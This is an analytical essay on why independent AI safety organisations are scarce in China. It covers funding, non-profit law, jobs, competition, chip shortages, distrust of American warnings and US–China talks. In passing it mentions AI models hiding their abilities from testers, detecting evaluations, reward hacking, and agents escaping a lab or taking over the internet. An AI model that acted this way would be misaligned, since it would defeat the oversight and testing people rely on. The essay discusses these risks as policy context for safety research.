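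The large share of Chinese donations that comes from enterprises may matter even more for AI safety. About two-thirds of American giving comes from individuals, and the donors who built the Western safety network were individuals who could fund an unusual idea simply because they found it persuasive. A company has to justify a gift to its managers and shareholders, and an AI company that funded an independent safety group would be paying people to find fault with its products.

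Chinese technology companies fund research. In 2022 Tencent promised 10 billion yuan over ten years for basic science, and the money goes to scientists who already hold posts at universities and institutes. This fits Corvino's argument that both funding and rules favour work inside established institutions. Someone with a good idea but no post would first have to find a professor to work with.

A group without donors can sell services instead, but then its customers choose what it works on. A bank will pay to learn whether its chatbot leaks account details or breaks the content rules. It has no reason to pay for a study of whether models hide their abilities from testers, because the results would help its competitors just as much. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI for tests that covered loss of control, so there is some demand for work on frontier risk. But an organisation that relies on one developer's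 fees could lose them if it has to criticise that developer.

### Registering a non-profit

An independent group also needs a legal form. Chinese officials have wide discretion to refuse to register a non-profit, according to ICNL, an American centre that studies non-profit law. *The 2022 Global Philanthropy Environment Index*, which uses experts' scores, gave China 2.4 out of 5 for how freely people can set up a philanthropic organisation.

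The Council on Foundations' *Nonprofit Law in China* (2026) notes that the government created many of the country's registered associations and foundations or has close ties to them. Informal groups are generally more independent, but without legal status they struggle to sign contracts or employ anyone. Many founders therefore register as businesses, which lets them open a bank account and hire staff but makes it much harder to raise donations.

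Being unable to register can force a group in China to close. After the Sichuan earthquake in 2008, a relief office coordinated the work of over 100 non-governmental organisations, but it closed after 17 days because it could not register, according to CECC's *Earthquakes Expose China's Urgent Need for NGO Legal Reform* (2008). The office denied that the government had pressured it. If an earthquake relief office could not register, a group with an unfamiliar purpose like AI safety would hardly have fared better.

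The law has since become more favorable to non-profits in some ways. Corvino dates the growth of modern Chinese charity from the aftermath of that earthquake and treats the Charity Law of 2016 as a milestone. ICNL acknowledges that the law and related rules made it somewhat easier for registered Chinese non-profits to raise money at home, but its report on philanthropy law (ICNL, 2025) still called the independent sector small and fragile. Most people in China don't know what a non-profit is, and they trust government institutions more than non-profits. A new safety group would have to explain to donors and recruits both what AI safety is and what a non-profit is.

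In 2023 the legislature amended the Charity Law, and Article 4 now states that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. This may change little in practice, since non-profits already had to accept Party supervision, but it makes the limits on their independence explicit.

How much those limits matter depends on what a group does. A group that tests whether models can help make a pathogen does work that officials also want done. A Chinese advocacy group like the Future of Life Institute would be in a much weaker position, because officials informally restrict advocacy, according to ICNL. The law therefore explains the absence of campaign groups better than the absence of small technical laboratories.

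### A foreign grant to a Beijing group

Western foundations could in principle make up for the lack of Chinese donors. Under the Overseas NGO Law, in force since 2017, a foreign non-profit can either register a representative office in China or file a temporary activity through a Chinese partner.

Suppose a California foundation wants to give $200,000 to four people in Beijing who study whether AI agents deceive their users. The four registered as a company because they could not register as a non-profit.

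To open a representative office, a foreign foundation would need sponsorship from a Chinese government body and approval from the police. It would then have to staff the office and submit plans and reports every year. That might be worthwhile for a foundation that expected to make dozens of grants, but not for one that wanted to make a single grant of $200,000.

So the foundation tries a temporary activity. Its partner has to be a state body, a public institution or a registered non-profit, which rules out the group's own company. A sympathetic professor persuades a university to take part. The university files the project with the police, receives the money in its own bank account and keeps separate books for it. If the university takes 10 percent for its costs, $180,000 remains. That pays three people $50,000 each and leaves $30,000 for computing power, so the fourth member keeps a job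 elsewhere. The permission lasts at most a year, and then the university has to file again.

The foundation has funded useful research, but it did so by creating a university project, and the paper would probably appear under the university's name. If the professor left or university administrators became nervous, the group would lose its income.

If the foundation used neither route, it could not legally carry out activities in China or pay anyone there to do so on its behalf. Even when a foundation follows the rules, Chinese organisations often have to report foreign contacts and get approval for foreign donations. ICNL says the authorities closely monitor organisations that take foreign money and sometimes harass them. A professor could reasonably turn down $200,000 for these reasons.

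Exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities come under separate rules, so a joint project between Berkeley and Tsinghua, for example, could avoid most of this procedure. Foreign money, like Chinese money, therefore reaches universities more easily than independent groups. This may partly explain why 20 of the 28 research groups on Concordia AI's latest list are at universities.

A foundation can also pay Chinese researchers to spend a year at a safety group in London or Singapore. That may be the most useful thing it can do for them as individuals, but some will stay abroad, and those who return will still need an employer.

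Western donors are showing some interest. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, advertised for grantmakers with a background in China in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. The new staff may mainly fund Western research about China, which is much of what CSET does. Donors also have reason to be cautious, because Chinese officials might mistake a sudden flow of American money into Chinese safety groups for a foreign influence campaign and turn against the whole subject.

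### The missing jobs

Lao Mein, a Chinese writer on LessWrong who had worked at smaller companies, guessed in the May 2023 post *AI Safety in China: Part 2* that China had 10 to 20 AI safety jobs in total. This was one person's guess, but it suggests how few openings someone interested in the subject could see.

Zhu Xiaohu, the founder of a small group called CSAGI, went ahead without a job. Zhu was working on "ontological crisis", which arises when an AI system's understanding of the world changes so much that its goals no longer clearly refer to anything. For example, a system might have the goal of protecting "people", defined as bodies of a certain kind. If it comes to understand the world in terms of particles and information, it has to decide what now counts as a person, and it may decide badly. Zhu hoped to analyse the problem with model theory, a branch of mathematical logic.

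*My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (Lao Mein, 2023), an earlier post, reported that the founder was paying for everything himself and could not find his way through Western non-profit funding. Zhu replied in the comments that a lack of money was slowing the work. Lao Mein then said that effective altruists in China had expressed interest in funding the group, and suspected that each side had been waiting for the other to make contact. If so, Zhu lacked an introduction to potential funders, which someone in the Bay Area might have got at a social event.

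When Lao Mein told colleagues about the risks of AI, they usually found them interesting, said they would consider changing jobs if a company working on the problem paid well, and went back to work. Lao Mein thought $50,000 to $100,000 would be a high salary for someone with a doctorate in the field, and that a few jobs at that pay would do more for AI safety than any number of speeches. Lao Mein also thought ten graduates doing technical work in Shanghai would achieve more than ten foreigners trying to build a community in Beijing.

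Well-paid posts have since started to appear, but inside companies. In October 2026 ByteDance's research unit, Seed, set up an Alignment and Preparedness team, began a worldwide search for 10 researchers and promised a long-term investment in AI safety, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). The team's name suggests a focus on frontier risk much more clearly than does the name of the data and *anquan* department ByteDance created in August. If Chinese companies have only five to ten people each working in this area, as CMLKevin and Sun estimate, 10 new researchers would be a large addition.

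Suppose a student in Hangzhou reads a translation of the essay that the student in Manchester read. She can take a course with a Chinese safety community and write a paper with friends, then look for a professor to supervise a doctorate on the subject or apply to ByteDance. Both are good options, and perhaps better paid or more secure than the ones in Manchester. But her professor would have a say in her topic, and ByteDance would have a say in whether she published unfavorable findings about its models. She has almost nowhere to work where she could test ByteDance's models and publish whatever she found.

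New organisations could help more independent safety groups form. Labenz attended the launch of an AI safety hub in Beijing in July 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution. A hub can offer people workspace, advice and contact with others in the field, but it needs steady funding to pay salaries.

### Effective altruism and the argument from culture

Lao Mein also offered a cultural explanation. In the first post, Lao Mein called effective altruism "foreign and repulsive to the Chinese mindset" and claimed that people in China consider wanting to change the world a childish reason for going to college. Lao Mein added in the comments, "We hold volunteering in contempt." Lao Mein argued that many Chinese people remember living on a fraction of their present income and see no reason to give money to strangers who are better off than they themselves once were, so an argument for AI safety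 that starts from altruism would fail. Lao Mein wanted the field to cut its ties with effective altruism and present itself as technical work.

Lao Mein thought the other cultural problem was a shortage of people who could move between Western effective altruism and Chinese technical circles. The Chinese forums on these subjects contained mostly foreigners and people living abroad, who wrote in English and repeated Western ideas. Lao Mein could see no field in China, although effective altruists had been trying to build one for more than five years.

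One commenter objected that the post contained very little argument and "~0 evidence", for instance from Chinese newspapers. The objection is fair, because Lao Mein relied on conversations and impressions and gave readers almost nothing they could check.

The few claims by Lao Mein that readers can check have not held up well. Lao Mein begged people never to translate *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's long fan fiction that brought many Western readers to LessWrong, saying Chinese readers would find it unbearable. Someone replied that a translation already existed and had pretty good reviews. Lao Mein also wrote that only one group in China was doing technical alignment work. Six months later, Concordia AI listed 13 groups working on frontier safety. Concordia's definition was broader, and most of the groups belonged to institutions that Lao Mein may not have had in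 mind, but the list still showed that China had a safety field.

Individuals in China also gave 33.9 billion yuan to charity in 2023. That is hard to reconcile with general contempt for giving, though at only about 24 yuan ($3) per person, it doesn't show that Chinese people are especially generous.

Another commenter, who was from China but had not lived there since 2015, knew many young people who cared about equality and altruism. The Chinese magazine *Sanlian Life Week* had recently interviewed this commenter about AI safety. The interview got more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments, and several readers got in touch to say they were interested. This evidence is also anecdotal, and the commenter's friends are probably not typical, but the response to the interview shows that a Chinese audience for the subject existed in 2023.

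A reader made the debate's best point, which was that Lao Mein's colleagues were openly saying what most Americans do. Few American engineers work on safety for free either. They take fellowships and salaries, and many more of them joined the field once those existed. If engineers in both countries respond to pay, a lack of paid posts is enough to explain why so few Chinese engineers work on safety, without supposing that they care less about other people.

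Effective altruism probably influenced donors more than engineers. It gave a handful of very rich people a reason to spend tens of millions of dollars on a problem that most experts then considered far-fetched. China has plenty of technology billionaires, but none is known to have done the same. This may be partly because of culture and partly out of caution, since rich people in China have good reason to avoid unusual causes that touch on a national priority.

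*On Social Reality in China* (alkjash, 2026) revived the cultural explanation. It describes a society with a stronger sense of shame, more cynicism about other people's motives and a nationalism that comes from insecurity. If that is accurate, people may be suspicious of a stranger who asks for help to save the world. But alkjash, a Chinese-American writer who left China at age four, draws mainly on relatives' generation and on Chinese dramas and novels, and labels the essay "intuitions and anecdotes". The essay also warns that younger people reject some of these attitudes, and they are the ones a new safety group would hire.

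Some of the distance between the two communities was the Western side's choice. In 2018 Benjamin Todd, a British leader of effective altruism, advised the movement not to rush into translating its material, because a bad first impression would be hard to correct. A commenter in *Question about contacting EAs in China*, a thread on the movement's forum, says that Todd's advice delayed most Chinese translations for many years. The comment sounds sarcastic and may exaggerate his influence. But if effective altruists did delay translations, the small number of Chinese effective altruists doesn't prove that the ideas lack appeal in China.

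Translation has since picked up, with projects such as Babel Translation and Thoughts Memo bringing writing on AI safety to Chinese readers. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* records five meetings of the International Dialogues on AI Safety since October 2023, two in Britain, two in China and one in Italy. These meetings connect eminent scientists, who already have posts and funding, but do much less for someone in Zhu's position.

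### Whether Chinese researchers were indifferent

An article from 2021 is strong evidence against the simpler explanation that independent groups are lacking because Chinese researchers did not care about catastrophic risk. Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and five colleagues published *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Huang and Gao both sat on a committee that advises the government on AI strategy.

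The article traces the danger of AGI to models that people can't interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and systems that might develop a will of their own and escape control. It proposes judging a system by its abilities, motives and behaviour, much as DeepSeek's 2026 policy separates what a model can do from what it tends to do. It also discusses how developers might choose a system's motives and give it human values, drawing on *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that persuaded many Western donors and researchers to take up the subject. It cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that helped turn alignment into ordinary machine-learning research.

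So by 2021 senior Chinese scientists had read the same books as the founders of the Western groups and taken them seriously. One article doesn't show that many of their colleagues agreed, and Lao Mein could still be right that engineers find the subject interesting and then forget about it. Lao Mein also writes in a second post that people in China consider AI safety less weird than people in the West do. The engineers Lao Mein describes give the subject low priority, but they aren't hostile to it or ignorant of it.

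Later evidence points to growing interest. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on the risks of advanced AI. The next day AI Era, an influential WeChat account, published an accurate but rather excited summary for its Chinese readers, according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026). In November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), some readers take this as the journal's own view, not a change of policy. The monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier safety roughly tripled between 2024 and April 2026.

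This interest mostly went into institutions that already existed. Huang led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and the heads of four start-ups discussed catastrophic risk at its 2024 conference. The China AI Safety and Development Association likewise consists of established organisations, and *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces it to some of the country's leading figures in AI. People this prominent did not need to found a small non-profit, and younger people who might have wanted to lacked the money.

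Safety work has grown inside Chinese universities and companies but hardly at all outside them, as one would expect if money, law and jobs were the main obstacles. General indifference to safety would have held back universities, companies and independent groups alike. A dislike of altruistic movements could still have played a part, because it would mostly affect non-profits. A Chinese donor could test these explanations by paying for twenty independent posts at the salaries Lao Mein suggested and seeing how many good people applied.

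## Competition, scarce computing power and distrust of American warnings

A lack of money and jobs can explain why China has so few independent safety groups, but not why Alibaba, which has plenty of money and staff, publishes so little about frontier risk. Competition, a shortage of chips and distrust of the Americans who warn about AI affect companies more directly.

### Liu Shengyu's arms race

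In mid-September 2026 Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek, posted an essay on his personal WeChat account about losing his craft to AI. Liu writes kernels, low-level programs that make a model's calculations run quickly on its chips. According to Yicai Global's *Key DeepSeek Engineer Sees AI Surpassing His Coding Skills Within a Year* (2026), he had just delivered a core kernel for DeepSeek's V4.1. He expects AI to write kernels as well as he does within six months to a year. The better his kernels are, the sooner that will happen, because they speed up the training of the next model.

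Liu saw no use in stopping alone. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a passage in which Liu imagines slacking off or even sabotaging the training. He reasoned that other companies' models would advance anyway and end his career in the same way, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

He worried mainly about his work and who would own AI. He foresaw either communism, with abundance for everyone, or a world like the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, in which a few companies keep the best AI for themselves. He therefore wants the most advanced models to be open and cheap. An American who fears losing control of AI might consider releasing such models openly the most dangerous thing DeepSeek could do.

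Americans use similar reasoning. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) says he often hears from people "around the AI industry" that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but can't unless China does, and China won't. These people don't necessarily work at the labs, but OpenAI made a related argument in its Charter, saying it had to be at the cutting edge to have any influence on safety.

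Both arguments assume that others will act the same way whatever one party decides. That is reasonable for Liu, whom DeepSeek could replace, but less so for a leading company or a government, whose decisions affect what its rivals do. Even one employee can have some influence by leaving. Zhang writes that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic put real fear into mainstream American society. The resignation changed what people were discussing, though it may not have delayed any model.

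### Why competition can't explain the difference by itself

Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose DeepSeek ranks the possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best):

| | Rival slows down | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek slows down | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek continues | 4 | 2 |

DeepSeek does better by continuing, whether or not its rival slows down. If the rival reasons the same way, both end up with a payoff of 2, although both would have preferred 3. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Thompson that this dynamic is real, but he doubts that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over the other. If he is right, slowing down alone would be less of a disadvantage than many people in the industry assume.

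American companies face the same dilemma. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compete fiercely, yet they still employ safety teams and publish test results. Competition has probably weakened safety work in both countries, and the American companies' retreat from their promises to pause is good evidence of that. But if competition alone kept companies from publishing safety tests, the American companies would have stopped too. To explain the difference between the countries, competition would have to be stronger in China or combine with something American companies don't face.

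One possible explanation is that China is behind the leaders. If everyone slowed down equally, DeepSeek would stay behind, so it might prefer a continued race to a joint slowdown, in which case it faces no dilemma. The Chinese commentator Zimubang, writing about Liu's essay, said more bluntly that slowing down protects the leader and is suicide for those catching up. This explains well why Chinese companies oppose a slowdown, but not why they would skip a safety test.

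Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute, told Thompson that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers and think they can piggyback on American work on alignment and security. For example, if twenty Anthropic researchers worked for a year to find a way to reduce reward hacking and then published it, two engineers at Moonshot might reproduce it in a month. This could explain why Chinese companies do little original alignment research, but it applies less well to safety evaluations, because a test of Claude doesn't show what Kimi will do.

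The race may not be more intense in China, either. American politicians talk about it at least as dramatically. Shuxian Liu and David Gray Widder recall in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (2026) that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic leader, spoke of AI's "Sputnik moment" after DeepSeek's success in January 2025. According to Sheehan, Xi Jinping sees AI mainly as a way to improve many other industries. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of observations from July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, Kristy Loke argues that Beijing, by committing to openness, implicitly rejects the idea that a lead of a few months is decisive.

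Commercial competition in China is harsh. Graylin reports that more than 100 models were on show at the 2025 conference and far fewer a year later, and that chatbots earn little at home. But the companies under the most commercial pressure do not do the least about safety. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he wanted only a reasonable profit and had given up good businesses such as video generation, according to Beijing Business Today. Gao Xi, a DeepSeek engineer, says the company is competing against time rather than other developers, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster* (2026). Yet DeepSeek published almost nothing about frontier risk for years, while Zhipu and Moonshot, which need sales much more, delayed or weakened models that could hack.

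### Chips for testing, training and customers

A chip running a safety test can't train the next model or process a customer's request at the same time. How much this matters depends on the kind of safety work.

Suppose a company with 10,000 chips wants to test an agent on 2,000 tasks, with 50 attempts at each. Each attempt takes half an hour, and a machine with eight chips can run 20 attempts at once. The 100,000 attempts take 2,500 machine-hours, or 20,000 chip-hours. The company has 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, so the test uses about 0.3 percent of them. Testing ten versions of the model would use about 3 percent.

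Alignment research can require much more computing power, because researchers often need to train a model in two ways and compare the results. If a training run takes 5,000 chips for two months, repeating it uses as much computing power as 360 rounds of the test above. Researchers can save money by using smaller models, but the results may not carry over to the large one. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a shortage of chips should hurt ambitious research much more than routine testing.

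Chinese labs are short of computing power. People at the Shanghai conference told Graylin that Huawei's chips were roughly two generations behind the leading foreign ones. Chinese labs still train their best models largely on Nvidia hardware that they access through partners abroad, and their engineers spend a lot of time adapting models to Chinese chips. Beijing Business Today reported that Moonshot stopped taking new consumer subscriptions in July because demand for Kimi K3 had overwhelmed its servers. A company turning away paying customers has a strong reason not to set machines aside for testers.

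Several people told Graylin that scarce computing power harms safety because labs with few resources are more likely to cut corners. They also argued that the United States would let China have more chips if it really cared about safety. This is plausible, but it also suits people who want Washington to lift its export controls. Graylin names no developer that cancelled or shortened a test because it lacked chips, and no case seems to be publicly documented.

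Other facts fit the argument poorly:

- Alibaba has its own cloud business, and Mistral, being French, faces no comparable American chip restrictions. Neither had published the biological or cyber tests that the Future of Life Institute looked for.
- Shanghai AI Laboratory works in the same country as DeepSeek and runs OpenCompass, a system that tests open and closed models on hundreds of benchmarks. The laboratory has state support and fewer customers to serve, so the comparison isn't perfect.
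- Writing a safety framework or publishing the results of a finished test takes almost no computing power.

Graylin also found that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of following government rules, and more chips wouldn't change that. Huawei planned to start delivering its Atlas 950, which links up to 8,192 chips into one system, in late 2026. If a lack of chips were the main obstacle, developers with access to such systems should do more safety research within a year or two.

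### Beijing's answer to Dario Amodei

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown in AI development in an essay. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet in six to 12 months, and said that pacing AI globally would require cooperation with China. He also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

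The Chinese response was quick and hostile. On Sunday *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI and said it was full of provisions to contain China. On Monday Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt global governance of AI. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports both responses.

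Chinese readers understandably took Amodei's essay as containment, since he openly asked the American government to keep China behind. The timing made this worse. A few days earlier, three American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models through distillation. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said the United States wanted a monopoly. The day after the essay appeared, President Trump played down the calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

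Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States was also restricting China's access to computing power. Amodei could answer that a country can limit a rival's weapons and still negotiate with it, as the Americans and Soviets did. But each of those countries had weapons it could offer to give up, whereas China would be agreeing to slow down while already behind, with fewer chips and no promise of more.

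Chinese engineers were angrier than the diplomats. Liu wrote, in the most widely shared passage of his essay, that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He admitted he was putting it dramatically. The post drew more than 100,000 views in two days. According to the Korean site iNews24, Liu added the next day that these were his personal views and that Anthropic hadn't been his main subject.

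Comments on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported him, according to Zhang. Some called Amodei an alarmist, and others called Anthropic "techno-fascist". People who comment on a viral post tend to agree with it, so the comments are poor evidence of what most Chinese researchers think. More worryingly, Zhang writes that the Chinese who know the American AI community best are starting to conclude that it is motivated only by hostility to China.

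Zhang thinks they are partly wrong. At a machine-learning conference in Seoul, she told a Chinese attendee that Amodei sincerely believes democracies should dominate a technology this powerful. The man was baffled that this was the whole explanation. She says political analysts in Beijing look for American motives in balance sheets and polls, and often miss how deeply some Americans believe what they say. But that sincerity may not reassure anyone in China, because a competitor who exaggerates a danger to make money might settle for a deal, while someone who sincerely thinks China must never lead will want to keep the chip controls.

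Chinese officials and companies seem able to reject Amodei's motives and still accept much of what he says about the dangers of AI, including loss of control. On the same Monday that Guo rebuked him, the standards committee TC260 published a framework that lists preventing loss of control among its five principles. Less than three months later, Liu's own employer included loss of control in its release policy.

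Distrust of American warnings probably does more damage to the research network. A Chinese researcher who quotes Anthropic on AI deception may have to explain to colleagues that the concern isn't a pretext for export controls. Joint projects with Americans become harder to defend, and foreign grants, which Chinese law already restricts, look more suspicious. Nobody has measured these effects, but they would be larger for independent groups than for Tsinghua or Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose official standing protects them.

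### Official talks

The Chinese leadership has asked for cooperation on AI safety throughout this quarrel. Xi talked about safety at length in his speech to July's conference in Shanghai, where a leading safety researcher joked that Xi's remarks "could have been written by me". When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, he urged both countries to address the risks of AI and keep it under human control. Trump said he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

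Xi's words were easy for him to say, and he could mean several things by *anquan* (safety). But "human control" is more specific, and Western researchers worry about it too.

The US and Chinese governments held no official dialogue on AI between May 2024 and Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to start one. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls the length of the gap remarkable. Unofficial talks continued during this time. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), R. David Edelman describes seven years of dialogue on AI and national security in which he took part, and says both sides are concerned about cyberattacks and biological risks.

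Contacts then became more frequent. The two countries' science officials met on the sidelines of a G20 meeting in North Carolina, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*. Negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in September. At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and planned a separate AI dialogue for November, as Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.

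If an experimental agent escaped from a Chinese lab and broke into an American hospital's computers, Washington might take this for a deliberate attack. With a working channel to Washington, Beijing could say within hours that it was an accident, share what it knew about the agent and ask for help in stopping it. Participants at the Shanghai conference cited the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, which helped the American and Soviet navies avoid collisions and misunderstandings even though their governments didn't trust each other.

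Few details of the AI channel have been published, and it may repeat earlier problems. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that past efforts turned into airings of grievances or failed because of unrelated disputes. New American curbs on AI chips were already straining relations around the time of the Shenzhen summit, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). The summit's most definite result concerned military AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

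These talks show that distrust doesn't prevent officials from discussing AI safety, but the talks do little for the research network because they connect ministries rather than researchers.

### Travel by AI staff

While its diplomats were arranging talks, China made it harder for some of its AI researchers to go abroad. Bloomberg reported on 26 May 2026 that people doing strategically important AI work at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel overseas. The article, carried by Bloomberg Law as *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), relies on unnamed sources. Reuters repeated the story but said it could not immediately verify it, so most later accounts depend on Bloomberg's reporting.

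Beijing had long imposed such limits on some academics and on executives of state-owned companies. Nusca (2026) notes in *China restricts travel for top AI talent* that the focus on AI and the extension to private firms were new. The rules cover some founders, researchers and executives, but outsiders don't know exactly which ones.

In late September Bloomberg reported that the travel limits now extended to some spouses and children, even for short trips. According to a summary of that report by the Taiwanese site Newtalk, this is not a blanket ban. Regulations in force since 15 September also let the authorities stop anyone from leaving China who breaks technology export rules and may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. These regulations are public, so the evidence for a general tightening doesn't depend on Bloomberg's sources.

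This has probably reduced contact with foreign researchers. Suppose a DeepSeek engineer who works on reward hacking wants to attend a three-day alignment workshop in Berkeley. She would have to ask for approval, explain why the trip is worth the risk, and perhaps wait until after the workshop for an answer. Her manager may prefer that she not apply at all. The authorities are probably most reluctant to allow travel by the people foreign safety researchers most want to meet.

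But there is no direct evidence of a decline. Chinese people still attended the Seoul conference in the summer, though the one Zhang describes was not a technical expert and may never have needed approval. Concordia AI's delegation visited OpenAI in October, but Concordia AI doesn't build frontier models. Foreigners can also travel to China, as many did for the Shanghai conference. Someone could test the effect by counting how many Alibaba and DeepSeek researchers presented papers in person at foreign conferences before and after May 2026.

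Even a steep fall would explain little about why the network is thin, because Chinese companies published little on frontier risk, and independent groups were scarce, well before 2026. The travel limits can only worsen an existing problem.

### Kyle Chan's climate analogy

Kyle Chan, who writes about Chinese technology and industrial policy, thinks foreign pressure is the wrong way to interest Beijing in AI risk. In *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026), he argues that China took climate change seriously once its leaders saw it as a threat to China, and the same could happen with AI.

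China helped found the UN's climate panel in 1988 but resisted binding limits on its emissions for years. Its factories were growing so fast that peak demand for electricity often exceeded supply by 10 to 20 percent. Some Chinese commentators alleged a "low-carbon conspiracy" by the West to use climate change to hold China back. *Global Times* wrote about Amodei in very similar terms.

Chan puts the turning point in the late 2000s. Twelve government agencies spent four years studying what warming would do to China, and their 2006 report found that it was already threatening ecosystems and the food supply. In 2011 the government made clean technology a core part of its five-year plan, and talk of a conspiracy faded, possibly in part because of censorship. China now makes most of the world's solar panels and batteries. Chan thinks China's leaders are sincere about the climate, because if they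 wanted only energy security, they would keep burning the country's abundant coal.

The report didn't change China's position immediately. In 2007 President Hu Jintao still said that rich countries should cut their emissions first and that development was the priority for poorer ones. Still, by analogy, a study by Chinese agencies of what AI-assisted hacking could do to Chinese power stations would probably persuade more officials than another essay from San Francisco. Graylin came to a similar conclusion in Shanghai, that proposals to stop criminals from using AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks have better prospects than proposals about loss of control.

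The analogy is also weaker in other ways. Clean technology gave China an enormous export industry and reduced its dependence on imported oil. Testing whether a model deceives its users earns much less, and a bad result can delay a product. Safer agents might sell better, but customers find it hard to judge how safe an agent is.

There is also much less time to act on AI than there was on climate change. China took 23 years to get from joining the climate panel to the 2011 plan. If AI improves as quickly as Liu expects, even the five years between the national report and the plan would be far too long.

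Governments can measure temperatures, droughts and carbon emissions, and the damage from warming builds up visibly. Losing control of AI may give no gradual warning, and the danger is hard to measure beforehand when models can detect that they are being tested. Cyberattacks are more like climate change, because victims notice them and officials can count the losses.

The Chinese state organised its own response to climate change through ministries, plans and large companies. If AI safety became a domestic priority in the same way, developers would probably face stricter tests and universities would get more money, but independent groups would still need donors and permission to register.
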